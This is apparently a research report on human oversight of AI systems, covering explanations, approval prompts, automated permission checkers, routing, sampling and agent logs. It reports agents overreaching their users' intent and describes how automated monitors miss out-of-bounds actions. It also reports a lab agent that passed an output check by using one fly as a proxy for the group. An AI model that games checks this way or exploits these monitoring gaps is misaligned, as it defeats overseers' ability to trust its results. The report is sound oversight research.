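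Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested whether explanations help people catch errors in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance, so there was no sign that explanations made them better at catching errors. Overall accuracy rose by about three points, to 65%, which is still below the 75% they would have scored by accepting all the AI's advice.

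The finding on wrong advice is less certain than it looks because it rests on about 960 judgements, half of them made with explanations. A rough calculation gives a margin of error of about six points either way, so explanations could have raised the share of errors caught by as much as four points or lowered it by as much as eight. A deployer running a small trial with an AI that is wrong less often will have far fewer judgements of wrong advice and should expect a wider margin.

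Some participants also saw separate verdicts that the AI had reached from the photographs and from the car's specifications. When the two verdicts agreed, showing them reduced the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 37.5% to 25.0%. The researchers had arranged the cases so that agreement didn't indicate whether the advice was right. Both verdicts came from the same model, and participants had wrongly treated their agreement as independent confirmation. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them had almost no effect.

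### Whether to combine people and AI at all

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments to test whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone. On average, the combinations beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Adding explanations made no significant difference to the combinations' performance.

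People working with an AI did better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, the AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a task well also know when to distrust advice about it. If so, an organisation that wants its overseers to catch errors should start by choosing people who are good at the task, because explanations of the AI's answers are a poor substitute for the ability to work out the answers themselves.

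Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI fell short of the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. That is evidence for explanations, but the comparison was exploratory and drew on different experiments, which may have differed in other ways. A gain over people working alone can also come from accepting more advice, as it did with the used cars.

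### When checking is cheaper than redoing the work

Explanations do help in some cases, although the average hides this. Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argues that over-reliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefit. On this account, many explanations fail because they don't make checking easy enough. To test this, experiments varied the effort and the benefit as participants tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem.

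Suppose an overseer expects 15% of the AI's advice to be wrong and would spend 20 minutes to avoid accepting one bad recommendation. A check that always reveals an error is then worth up to 0.15 × 20, or 3 minutes per case. If checking means redoing a 10-minute assessment, the overseer will skip it. If the explanation points to the one document that settles the matter, and reading it takes a minute, the overseer will read it. But if the AI improves until only 2% of its advice is wrong, a check is worth just 24 seconds, and the overseer will skip the one-minute check too. Explanations that help people catch a mediocre system's errors may therefore stop helping as the system improves.

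*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) similarly argues that an explanation helps to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, which differs from describing how the system reached it. Knowing that mileage weighed heavily in a car's valuation doesn't help anyone decide whether the valuation is right, but a list of recent sales of similar cars might. A study in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) fits this pattern. Explanations increased people's trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while clickable sources encouraged them to accept right suggestions and discouraged them from accepting wrong ones.

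Whether people can check an explanation also depends on the task. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tried several kinds of support on visual puzzles and LSAT logic questions. They selected cases so that the AI was right 60% of the time, and counted how often people replaced its wrong answer with the right one. Correcting a wrong answer is harder than rejecting it, because each problem had several options.

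On the logic questions, people who saw only the AI's answer corrected 27.5% of its errors and accepted 62.5% of its right answers. Those who also saw an explanation written by the AI corrected 47.5% of its errors and accepted 89.2% of its right answers. Their overall accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 60% for the AI alone. On the visual puzzles, people with AI-written explanations corrected only 16.2% of errors. Those who saw the AI's probability for each option corrected 37.5%, although with 20 people in each group this difference could be chance. The results probably differed between the tasks because a reader can check a verbal argument against the wording of a logic question, but a reader given a description of a visual pattern still has to work out the pattern.

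Explanations helped people catch errors on the logic questions, but that test also had only 20 people per group, and people still missed more than half of the AI's errors. It is still the clearest evidence here that explanations can help, and it suggests that a deployer should test them on its own task instead of relying on the average result.

The deployer should not judge that test by asking overseers how confident they feel. In another of the puzzle studies by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and once more after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% with the AI's answer and was 48.8% with the explanation. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose when they saw the explanation.

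### Making people think before they see the advice

Another way to reduce over-reliance is *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts the habit of accepting whatever the machine suggests and makes people weigh the evidence for themselves. The most common form requires a person to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice. Other forms delay the advice or ask the person to write down why it might be wrong. The technique comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

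According to *AI Watchdog*, cognitive forcing has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations in one-off decisions. But in a study of 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, three versions of it failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among participants less inclined to effortful thinking, who may be the people an organisation most needs it to help.

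*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people often found the most effective forcing functions frustrating, complex or cumbersome. A manager who lets staff choose the interface they like best may therefore end up with the one that helps them catch the fewest errors. Forcing also reduces the savings that led the organisation to buy the system, because somebody has to work through each case before seeing the advice. This extra work is easier to justify for a few irreversible decisions than for thousands of routine ones.

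*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a trivia tournament in which teams of experienced, motivated players agreed on an answer before seeing suggestions from two AI teammates, then gave a final answer. They swapped a right answer for a wrong suggestion only 1.7% of the time, and missed a chance to adopt a right suggestion 3.9% of the time. The tournament had no comparison group that saw the AI suggestions first, so the low rate of over-reliance may be due as much to the players' skill as to answering first.

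Committing to an answer first also has a risk, because people become attached to their answers. When one AI teammate agreed with a team's wrong answer, the rate of missed chances rose to 64.5%. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. This again favours explanations that people can check.

The procedure is useful even where it doesn't change anyone's mind, because an organisation that records the person's answer before and after the advice can later count how often the AI turned a right judgement into a wrong one. The final decision alone doesn't show whether the person agreed with the AI after thinking it through or by reflex.

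### What explanations let affected people do

People subject to a decision use explanations differently from overseers. They see only their own case, and they usually want to change the outcome or find out whether it was fair. Some laws give them a right to an explanation, but its value depends on what they can do with it. *Beyond Transparency*, a political theory paper by Pamuk from the University of Oxford, compares two prominent approaches by what each enables citizens to do and who gains power as a result.

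A *counterfactual explanation* tells someone what would have to be different for the decision to change. For example, an applicant for a residence permit might learn that they would have succeeded with more money in the bank. This kind of explanation is easy to understand, shows people what to change before they apply again, and doesn't require the agency to reveal the model. It was never mainly a tool for overseers, and Haag found no benefit from it for people making decisions with AI advice (estimated effect −0.02).

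Pamuk argues that an applicant who gets this help still doesn't learn the reasons for the decision or whether the system is reliable, and has to take the advice on trust. Usually any of several changes would reverse a decision, so whoever designs the explanation chooses which to mention and thereby influences how people live. Pamuk imagines a child-protection agency whose algorithm tells parents what they must do to keep their child, such as giving up alcohol or moving house. Parents would have little choice but to obey, even if the conditions made no sense to them. The advice would help them get the result they want, but it would also give the state power over their private lives.

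One objection is that human caseworkers set conditions too. Pamuk answers that parents can question a caseworker and argue their side. This is convincing for a fully automated service, but less so where a caseworker delivers the algorithm's conditions and has the authority to change them.

Counterfactuals can also help people catch factual errors in their own cases, a use to which Pamuk gives little attention. People know the facts of their own lives, so they can check them with almost no effort and more easily than any overseer could. If an agency writes that a benefit would have continued had the claimant worked fewer than 16 hours a week, and the claimant works 10, the claimant can tell that the agency's records are wrong. But this check cannot detect a bad rule applied to accurate facts.

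*Transparency*, in Pamuk's comparison, means disclosing how the model works and which inputs contributed to its outputs. It gives people grounds for appeal and allows experts to look for bias and mistakes. But it gives most citizens too much technical detail and too little guidance on what it means, so they depend on specialists to interpret the disclosures, who often work for the companies that build the systems. The popular methods for estimating each input's contribution also often rely on a simpler stand-in model, which may not match the original closely.

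In defending disclosure, Busuioc and colleagues expect lawyers, academics and campaign groups to examine the records on the public's behalf. But Pamuk argues that such intermediaries acquire power of their own, and that citizens may have no way to hold them to account. How serious this problem is depends on who the intermediaries are, since a university researcher with no stake in the system is a much safer guide than a consultant from the vendor.

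Pamuk instead proposes a *system-level justification*, in which officials defend the whole system in terms the public can understand. They would have to explain why they set it up, what it optimises and how well, and how it distributes benefits and burdens.

| | What people learn | What they can do | Whom they depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | What would have changed the decision in their case | Meet the stated condition, or correct a wrong fact | Whoever chose which condition to state |
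| Transparency about the model | How the model works and which inputs counted | Appeal or criticise, usually with expert help | Experts who interpret the disclosures |
| System-level justification | Why the system exists and who gains or loses by it | Challenge the system and the officials responsible for it | Institutions that can make officials answer |

Amsterdam's Participation Council needed this third kind of explanation, a justification of the whole system, because it objected to scoring welfare applicants at all. Explaining why the algorithm had flagged a particular person could not have answered that objection. But a justification of the whole system would do little for an applicant who was flagged because of a mistyped income. That applicant needs to see the figure and reach someone with the authority to correct it.

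## Fitting human review to the number of decisions

An overseer who could check an explanation still needs time to do it. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions a day and a proper review of each takes 3 minutes. Reviewing them all would take 5,000 hours. If a reviewer can manage 6 hours of careful work a day, the organisation needs about 830 reviewers:

reviewers needed = decisions per day × minutes per review ÷ (60 × hours each reviewer works)

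With 50 reviewers, the organisation has 300 hours of review time a day, or about 11 seconds per decision. If the reviewers spend 3 minutes on each decision, they will get through 6,000 a day, or 6% of the total. Requiring a person to review every decision doesn't add review time, so reviewers would still have only about 11 seconds for each one.

### What people do with approval prompts

The most detailed evidence on overloaded reviewers comes from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a developer's computer. Many show an approval prompt before an action that could do damage, and a developer may answer hundreds of prompts a day. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, studied how people respond to these prompts and published the results in August 2026, when it replaced most prompts with an automated check by default.

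According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for work it intends to do. Most commands are probably safe, and even a perfect reviewer would approve those, so the 97% doesn't prove that users are careless. But about 62% of users have bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that can do almost anything on a computer, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

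To find out whether people notice danger, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Nothing dangerous ran if they did.) Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automated check. Its published counts are enough to fill in the whole table:

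| | Check blocked it | Check missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person caught it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the check blocked 89.0%. People's catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat.

One might still want people as a second line of defence, to catch what the check misses. If the two made their mistakes independently, people would have caught 13.6% of the 116 missed commands, or about 16, and together they would have stopped:

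1 − (1 − 0.136) × (1 − 0.890) = 90.5%

People caught only 6 of the 116 commands that got past the check, so the check and the people together stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Having a person answer every prompt therefore raised the share caught by about half a percentage point.

### How far to trust the result

Anthropic sells Claude Code and reports that business customers who use the automated check complete about 25% more code changes, so it had a commercial reason to show that prompts don't work. The experiment also left out false alarms, so it can't show how many safe commands the testers or the check would have stopped. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic post from March 2026, gives some evidence on this. The check as it then stood blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's staff. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond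 what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, but the misses suggest that real overreach can be subtler than a planted command.

The testers also had no stake in the code, since they were working in a test environment. Developers whose own databases were at risk might read more carefully, but there is some reason to doubt that this would help much. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61%. For six of seven types of action, the 65 developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving without close review more often than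 the others did. The survey relied on self-reports and its sample wasn't representative, but high stakes alone evidently don't make people read prompts.

A smaller experiment by an independent researcher found people much more capable as reviewers. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach, although they spent only about 8 seconds on each prompt.

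That is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study, and the conditions probably explain much of the difference. Yan's participants only had to supervise. They saw 18 prompts in plain language that stated the recipient or the sum of money, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. Anthropic's testers were trying to finish a coding task, and each met one bad command among many ordinary ones. So 11 seconds may be enough for a simple decision that the prompt describes well, but it is much less likely to be enough for the hundredth technical command of the day when the previous ninety-nine were fine.

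Other studies of agents support this reading. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In most of those, users had set the agent to run everything without asking. In others, the prompt gave users too little information. For example, a request to run setup.py looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves any code hidden in the file.

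The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what overseers would catch in a hospital or benefits office, where the cases, training and pace differ. Anthropic makes its comparison with people clicking through prompts, and still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice makes sense only if users get few enough prompts to read them.

### Who controls the automated reviewer

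When there are too many actions for people to review, another AI model can review them. Claude Code allows edits inside the project folder and actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, without review. A separate model checks most other actions against the user's instructions and a set of rules. When this model blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

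Supporters of this arrangement can reasonably argue that it takes away very little control, because a person who approves almost everything by reflex wasn't determining what the agent did. With the check in place, that person can focus on the plan, and can still interrupt the agent, add rules or switch the check off. Experienced users already seem to work this way. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and more experienced users do so more often. But Wu and colleagues note that the experienced users also interrupt the agent more.

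The objection is that somebody has to control the reviewer. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature, and its documentation, *Auto-review*, explains that the agent's limits stay the same and "the difference is who reviews" a request to go beyond them. That is a large difference for human control. In Claude Code, Anthropic writes the check's fixed instructions and more than twenty default rules on what to block, and it decided that most individual users would start with the check switched on. Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, points out that a default also applies to everyone who never thought about it. *The Supervision Paradox* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper, makes the objection more general, arguing that automated checks can't remove the limit on human attention because people still have to verify the checks.

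An outside test shows how much automated permission checks depend on the rules they are given. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran three coding agents on deliberately ambiguous tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to delete old files from an experiment without mentioning that only the user's own files may be deleted. The products' automated checks approved between 54% and 93% of the out-of-bounds actions, and replacing the checking model with a stronger one didn't reliably help. The usual reason was that the rule the action broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up, which was the case for 132 of the 143 out-of-bounds actions.

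Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests. The checks missed between 8% and 26% of those actions, down from before, and blocked fewer legitimate ones. When the agents repeated the tasks with the rules in place, none of them proposed an out-of-bounds action in 384 runs. The added rules came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a busy user's rules would not be. Still, adding a rule about whose files the agent may delete helped more than improving the reviewer.

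Even a stated rule may not decide the outcome. In one run with the rules added, the Codex check rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium in risk, and approved 16 of them, so the vendor's way of weighing risk overrode the boundary the user had set. Most of the check's explanations referred to the action being reversible or small in scale.

Letting individual users set the rules doesn't fully solve the problem either. Yan asked one group of participants to set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. This group blocked less overreach than participants who had no rules and reviewed each action individually.

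Automated review can therefore preserve human control, but that control now lies with whoever writes the rules and can change them. A deployer has it if someone there decides what the check must block, tests it on the organisation's own cases, and can switch it off. Claude Code lets administrators add rules and disable the check. A deployer that accepts the default without examining it leaves these decisions to the vendor. It would then struggle to meet the tracing condition for meaningful human control, which requires a responsible person who understands what the system can do.

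### Fewer and larger checkpoints

Another remedy is to ask people to review whole plans instead of individual commands. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a mode in which Claude Code presents its plan for the user to edit and approve before any work begins. The company finds that people tend to want to exercise judgement at this level. The 39% rejection rate for plans is consistent with that finding, but it doesn't show that people catch more errors in plans than in commands, because they may reject a safe plan they simply don't like.

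Reviewing a larger unit can also help because, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes, the information a person needs to judge an action may lie outside that action. An agent might read a customer list and later post a summary of it on a public site. Each step is allowed, but a reviewer must see both to recognise the leak.

The difficulty is deciding how large the unit should be. If people check every step, they might as well do the work themselves. If they check only at the end, an early mistake can spoil everything after it. A simplified model shows the trade-off. Let *c* be the time a check takes, *p* the chance of an error at each step and *r* the time needed to redo a step. Checks cost *c*/*k* per step if they come every *k* steps, and redoing work costs roughly *prk*/2 per step, because an error falls on average halfway between two checks. The total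 is lowest when:

*k* ≈ √(2*c* / *pr*)

For a 30-step task in which each step has a 3% chance of error, a check takes half a minute and redoing a step takes one minute, it is best to check about every six steps. Checking and redoing then take about 5½ minutes, compared with 16 minutes when checking after every step and 11 minutes when checking only at the end.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a fuller model of this kind and tested it with 48 people who supervised agents and repaired their mistakes. Tasks took 13.54% less time with intermediate checks at points chosen using the model than with one check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred the intermediate checks. But in such models, the only harm from an error is the time lost in redoing work, so they don't justify delaying a check on an action that nobody can undo, such as a payment to the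 wrong person. An irreversible step therefore needs its own checkpoint, however well the plan is going.

### Routing by risk

Routing lets routine cases proceed without human review and sends risky ones to a person. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives illustrative figures from inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions by its coding agent, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent can do little harm. The other 720 would once have interrupted a person, but an automated reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

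At these rates, a system that makes 100,000 decisions a day would send 30 of them to people, who could review them properly in an hour and a half. Most of the reduction comes from the sandbox, a limit set beforehand, which alone would cut the daily review work from 5,000 hours to 360. That is still slightly more than 50 people can do.

Reviewers' workload depends heavily on the organisation's threshold for sending a decision to a person. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, built a prototype that approved the routine 90% of a coding agent's actions and sent anything sensitive to a person, as Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes. That split would be sensible for one team, but at 100,000 decisions a day it would send people 10,000 cases, or 500 hours of work. Fifty reviewers can handle at most 6% of the decisions without rushing.

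Routing can also fail after a case reaches a person. One group in Yan's experiment had a model that handled some actions and passed the rest to them. It passed on all seven overreach actions, but people approved 46% of them. Some of these approvals were harmless, since most people were happy for the assistant to phone the airport, but 16 of 44 people let it permanently delete an old work timesheet. Blocking everything the model passed on would have prevented all the overreach, but it would also have stopped three actions that the task required.

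For irreversible actions, it is therefore safer if the check blocks the action outright and a person has to deliberately lift the block. Claude Code does this for some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, and the user has to leave the automated mode or run the command personally to proceed. For other actions, the prompt should explain why a person is being asked to decide. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that the prompt should also show whether the action can be undone.

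### Capping the volume

An organisation can also limit the number of decisions to what its reviewers can handle. Naito argues that where errors are very serious and nobody can verify the outputs mechanically, an organisation can adjust only how fast the AI produces work, because reviewers have a biological limit and the law will continue to hold people responsible. He proposes hard caps on daily caseloads and a ban on approving cases in batches. He would also rotate reviewers between types of task, because people who see a lot of AI output may lose skill by starting to treat its usual patterns as correct.

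His strongest argument is that better accuracy doesn't guarantee less harm. Suppose a drug regulator receives 1,000 applications a year and wrongly approves 0.1% of them, which is one harmful drug. AI then makes applications so cheap that 100,000 arrive, and better screening cuts the error rate to 0.01%. The regulator is now ten times as accurate but approves ten harmful drugs a year instead of one. However, harm rises only if volume grows faster than accuracy. If applications had only doubled, harm would have fallen by 80%.

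A cap also harms people by delaying decisions. If the organisation with 50 reviewers limits its system to 6,000 decisions a day, the other 94,000 have to wait or go through some other process. For benefit claims, the delay could do more damage than the errors. A cap also gives reviewers 3 minutes per case without ensuring that they use the time. It suits serious decisions that are few in number and can wait, where reviewers would otherwise sign off without properly examining the case. For example, Canada's requirement that a human make the final decision at the two highest levels of impact has little value unless departments also limit how many such decisions each official makes.

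### Sampling what nobody reviewed

All of these remedies leave some decisions that no person has looked at, and an organisation needs to know how many of them are wrong. Complaints and accidents are a poor guide. Anthropic's Claude Code now writes roughly 90% of its own code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) explains that the team aims for the least human review time that doesn't raise the number of incidents or reversed changes. That is a reasonable target for software, where faults often become obvious. But in a benefits office, a wrongful refusal may never be discovered, so a manager who cut review until incidents rose might end up eliminating it.

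A random sample measures the error rate directly. If a proportion *p* of decisions are wrong, the chance that a sample of *n* contains no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% sure that the rate is below *p*, the organisation needs a clean sample large enough to make that chance 5% or less:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3 / *p*

To show that the error rate is below 0.1%, reviewers need to check about 3,000 cases without finding an error. At 3 minutes each, this takes 150 hours, or half a day for 50 reviewers. If they find one error, they need to check about 4,750 cases in total, with no further errors, to support the same conclusion. A system that passes may still make up to 100 wrong decisions a day out of 100,000.

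The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they recognise only half, finding no errors in 3,000 cases shows only that the error rate is below 0.2%, and the organisation needs 6,000 cases to show that it is below 0.1%. If they were as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, it would need about 22,000. Reviewers of a sample should therefore work slowly and, where possible, decide each case before they see the system's answer. The organisation can measure how many errors they miss by placing known errors among the real cases.

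An overall error rate can also hide a problem in a small group. If 2% of applicants have an unusual kind of income, a sample of 3,000 will include about 60 of them. If reviewers find no errors in those 60 cases, they can conclude only that the group's error rate is below about 5%. The organisation has to sample such groups separately. It should also take a fresh sample after each update to the system, and include some cases that an automated check approved. Reviewing those cases is the most direct way for people to verify the check, as Naito says they must.

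For the system with 100,000 decisions a day and 50 reviewers, the remedies compare as follows. The first row assumes that the decisions are steps in 30-step tasks and that each plan takes 5 minutes to review.

| Remedy | What people review each day | Hours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger checkpoints | 3,333 plans | 278 | The agent can depart from a plan after approval |
| Routing by risk, at OpenAI's rates | 30 cases | 1.5 | Nobody sees the errors that the check approves |
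| Volume cap | All 6,000 decisions | 300 | The other 94,000 decisions have to wait |
| Random sampling | 3,000 decisions | 150 | Most errors take effect before anyone finds them |

An organisation can combine them. On a day when it takes a full sample and handles the 30 routed cases, it still has time for about 2,970 more reviews of 3 minutes each, which it should spend on irreversible decisions. If the system makes more irreversible decisions than that, the organisation needs to cap their number, hire more reviewers or take those decisions away from the system.

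## Making dashboards and logs lead to action

Reviewers who can look at only a few per cent of a system's decisions need a way to choose which ones to check. They usually use a log, which records each of the system's actions in order, or a dashboard, which summarises those records in a few figures or charts.

A dashboard can be accurate without enabling its viewer to act. Suppose a hospital's dashboard shows that doctors overruled the diagnostic tool in 4% of cases yesterday, up from 2% last week. The tool may have got worse, or some new doctors may be overruling correct results. The viewer can't tell which, doesn't know which patients to call back, and may not have the authority to suspend the tool.

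### Four components of oversight

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study of AI agents published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh divide what this viewer lacks into four components. *Knowledge* means understanding what a system can do and how it tends to fail. *Observation* means seeing and interpreting what it is doing, including the steps between the request and the result. *Control*, in their narrower sense of the word, means directing the system's work, for example by restricting the tools and data it can use. *Intervention* means pausing, redirecting or rolling back the system before errors compound. Intervention depends on the other three, because a person who can pause a system also needs to be able to tell when to do it.

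These roughly match the epistemic access and causal power that Sterz and colleagues require, with each split in two. Passi and Singh have no separate component for an overseer's alertness or motives, but they ask deployers to provide the time, training and authority that oversight needs.

In the agent systems studied, builders concentrated on intervention and neglected knowledge and observation. One reason is that a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what an agent has done. Most agents leave some account, but few people could use it in the time available.

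### Logs that take longer to read than the task is worth

Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, gave a trivia question to a team of five cooperating agents. It asked which two US cities where presidents were born lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages before they answered, and the log ran to 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, that is half an hour of reading to check the names of two cities, and anyone with a list of presidents' birthplaces could probably have worked out the answer sooner. The agents' answer was wrong. (The researchers had picked the question because the agents kept failing it.)

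In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better display helped people judge if a web-browsing agent had answered questions correctly. The participants were 12 employees of a large technology firm. For half the questions, they had the agent's ordinary log and screenshots. For the other half, they also had a list of the task's requirements, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, and a list of the assumptions it had made, all linked to the evidence.

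People took about 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer with the new display, compared with 271 with the old one. Accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, or from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. When people accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident about it with the new display (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6). The study is too small to rule out a real gain in accuracy, but the extra confidence in wrong answers is a bad sign.

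The ticks may be partly to blame, because the researchers based them on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. In an earlier study by the same team, people often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. They judged only 39% of wrong answers correctly when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, compared with 65% when shown requirements and assumptions, although the questions differed between the two displays.

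### The fly that stood in for the group

A reasonable-looking process at least gives people something to examine. Sometimes they check only the result, which can be right even if the method is wrong. Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory where a team tests how well AI agents perform ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to use data from videos to compare how fast fruit flies moved near a small light when it was on and when it was off. The laboratory's method is to average each fly's speed first and then average across the flies.

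One agent produced a result that the lead researcher called "numerically right but methodologically wrong". Its file was tidy and the figures were within the permitted margin of error, so the file passed the output check. The team found only by reviewing the agent's steps that it had used a single fly as a proxy for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

This can easily happen. Suppose the flies' speeds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 millimetres per second, and the check accepts any answer within 2 millimetres per second of the true average. The speed of one fly chosen at random would then pass about 38% of the time. If the team repeated the check on five separate groups of flies, the shortcut would pass all five less than 1% of the time. Output checks can expose a bad method if there are enough varied cases with known answers. In real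 research nobody knows the answer beforehand, so someone has to check the method.

The team could have told the agent to average each fly separately, but the scientists disagreed about how much of the method to put in a prompt. An agent that needs every step spelled out saves its user little work, and its success is weak evidence that it would do well with a shorter prompt.

### Showing what someone can act on

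In another of the laboratory's tasks, the agent had to label whether a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging through the air at each moment of its walk. The lead researcher checked the analysis with a plot of the positions of the left and right front legs over two seconds. A walking fly's legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't, the analysis has already gone wrong, and the researcher can stop before the agent produces any labels. Another plot showed the leg's speed, with a line at the cutoff between standing and swinging. It also shaded the periods when the fly was walking, because the labels mean nothing while it is grooming.

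Passi and Singh argue from examples like this that agent builders should aim for "actionable, not exhaustive, transparency". A display should show the few signs that let a person recognise a failure in time to intervene. Many builders instead show whatever is easy to record, such as a scrolling list of the agent's exchanges with its tools, which does little to help anyone notice that the agent has kept a false result. Passi and Singh didn't test the plot against a full log, but the plot was clearly a more practical way to check quickly whether the analysis still matched a walking fly.

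The plot would not reveal every error, however. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The lines on the plot would still alternate, so a person is unlikely to notice the mistake. An automated test could catch it by running the same analysis on a short clip in which someone has marked the exact frame where a leg lifts.

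Selective displays also require someone to decide in advance which failures to look for. Nobody at the laboratory had prepared a plot to show whether the agent had used one fly in place of the group, and the team discovered the shortcut only because it could reconstruct what the agent had done. A deployer can therefore show less on the screen but should keep the full log, which auditors will also need as evidence, and add a check to the screen whenever someone finds a new kind of failure in the log. In this case, a line reading "flies included: 1 of 12" would have revealed the shortcut.

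Some evidence suggests that people respond to signs as plain as that. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that passed the automated checks, and sometimes had a defect that made them fail. People readily identified the faulty code when a check visibly failed. When the checks passed, they often missed the defects while feeling highly confident, and some ran generic checks that couldn't have revealed the problem. Turning a known failure into a check that visibly fails is probably more useful than asking people to be vigilant.

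### When almost every alert is false

The next step is to have software check for failures and alert a person when it finds one. This works well when a simple test can detect the fault with certainty. Detection is much harder when harmful actions are rare and resemble harmless ones.

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 100 are harmful. A detector catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

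| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| No alert | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

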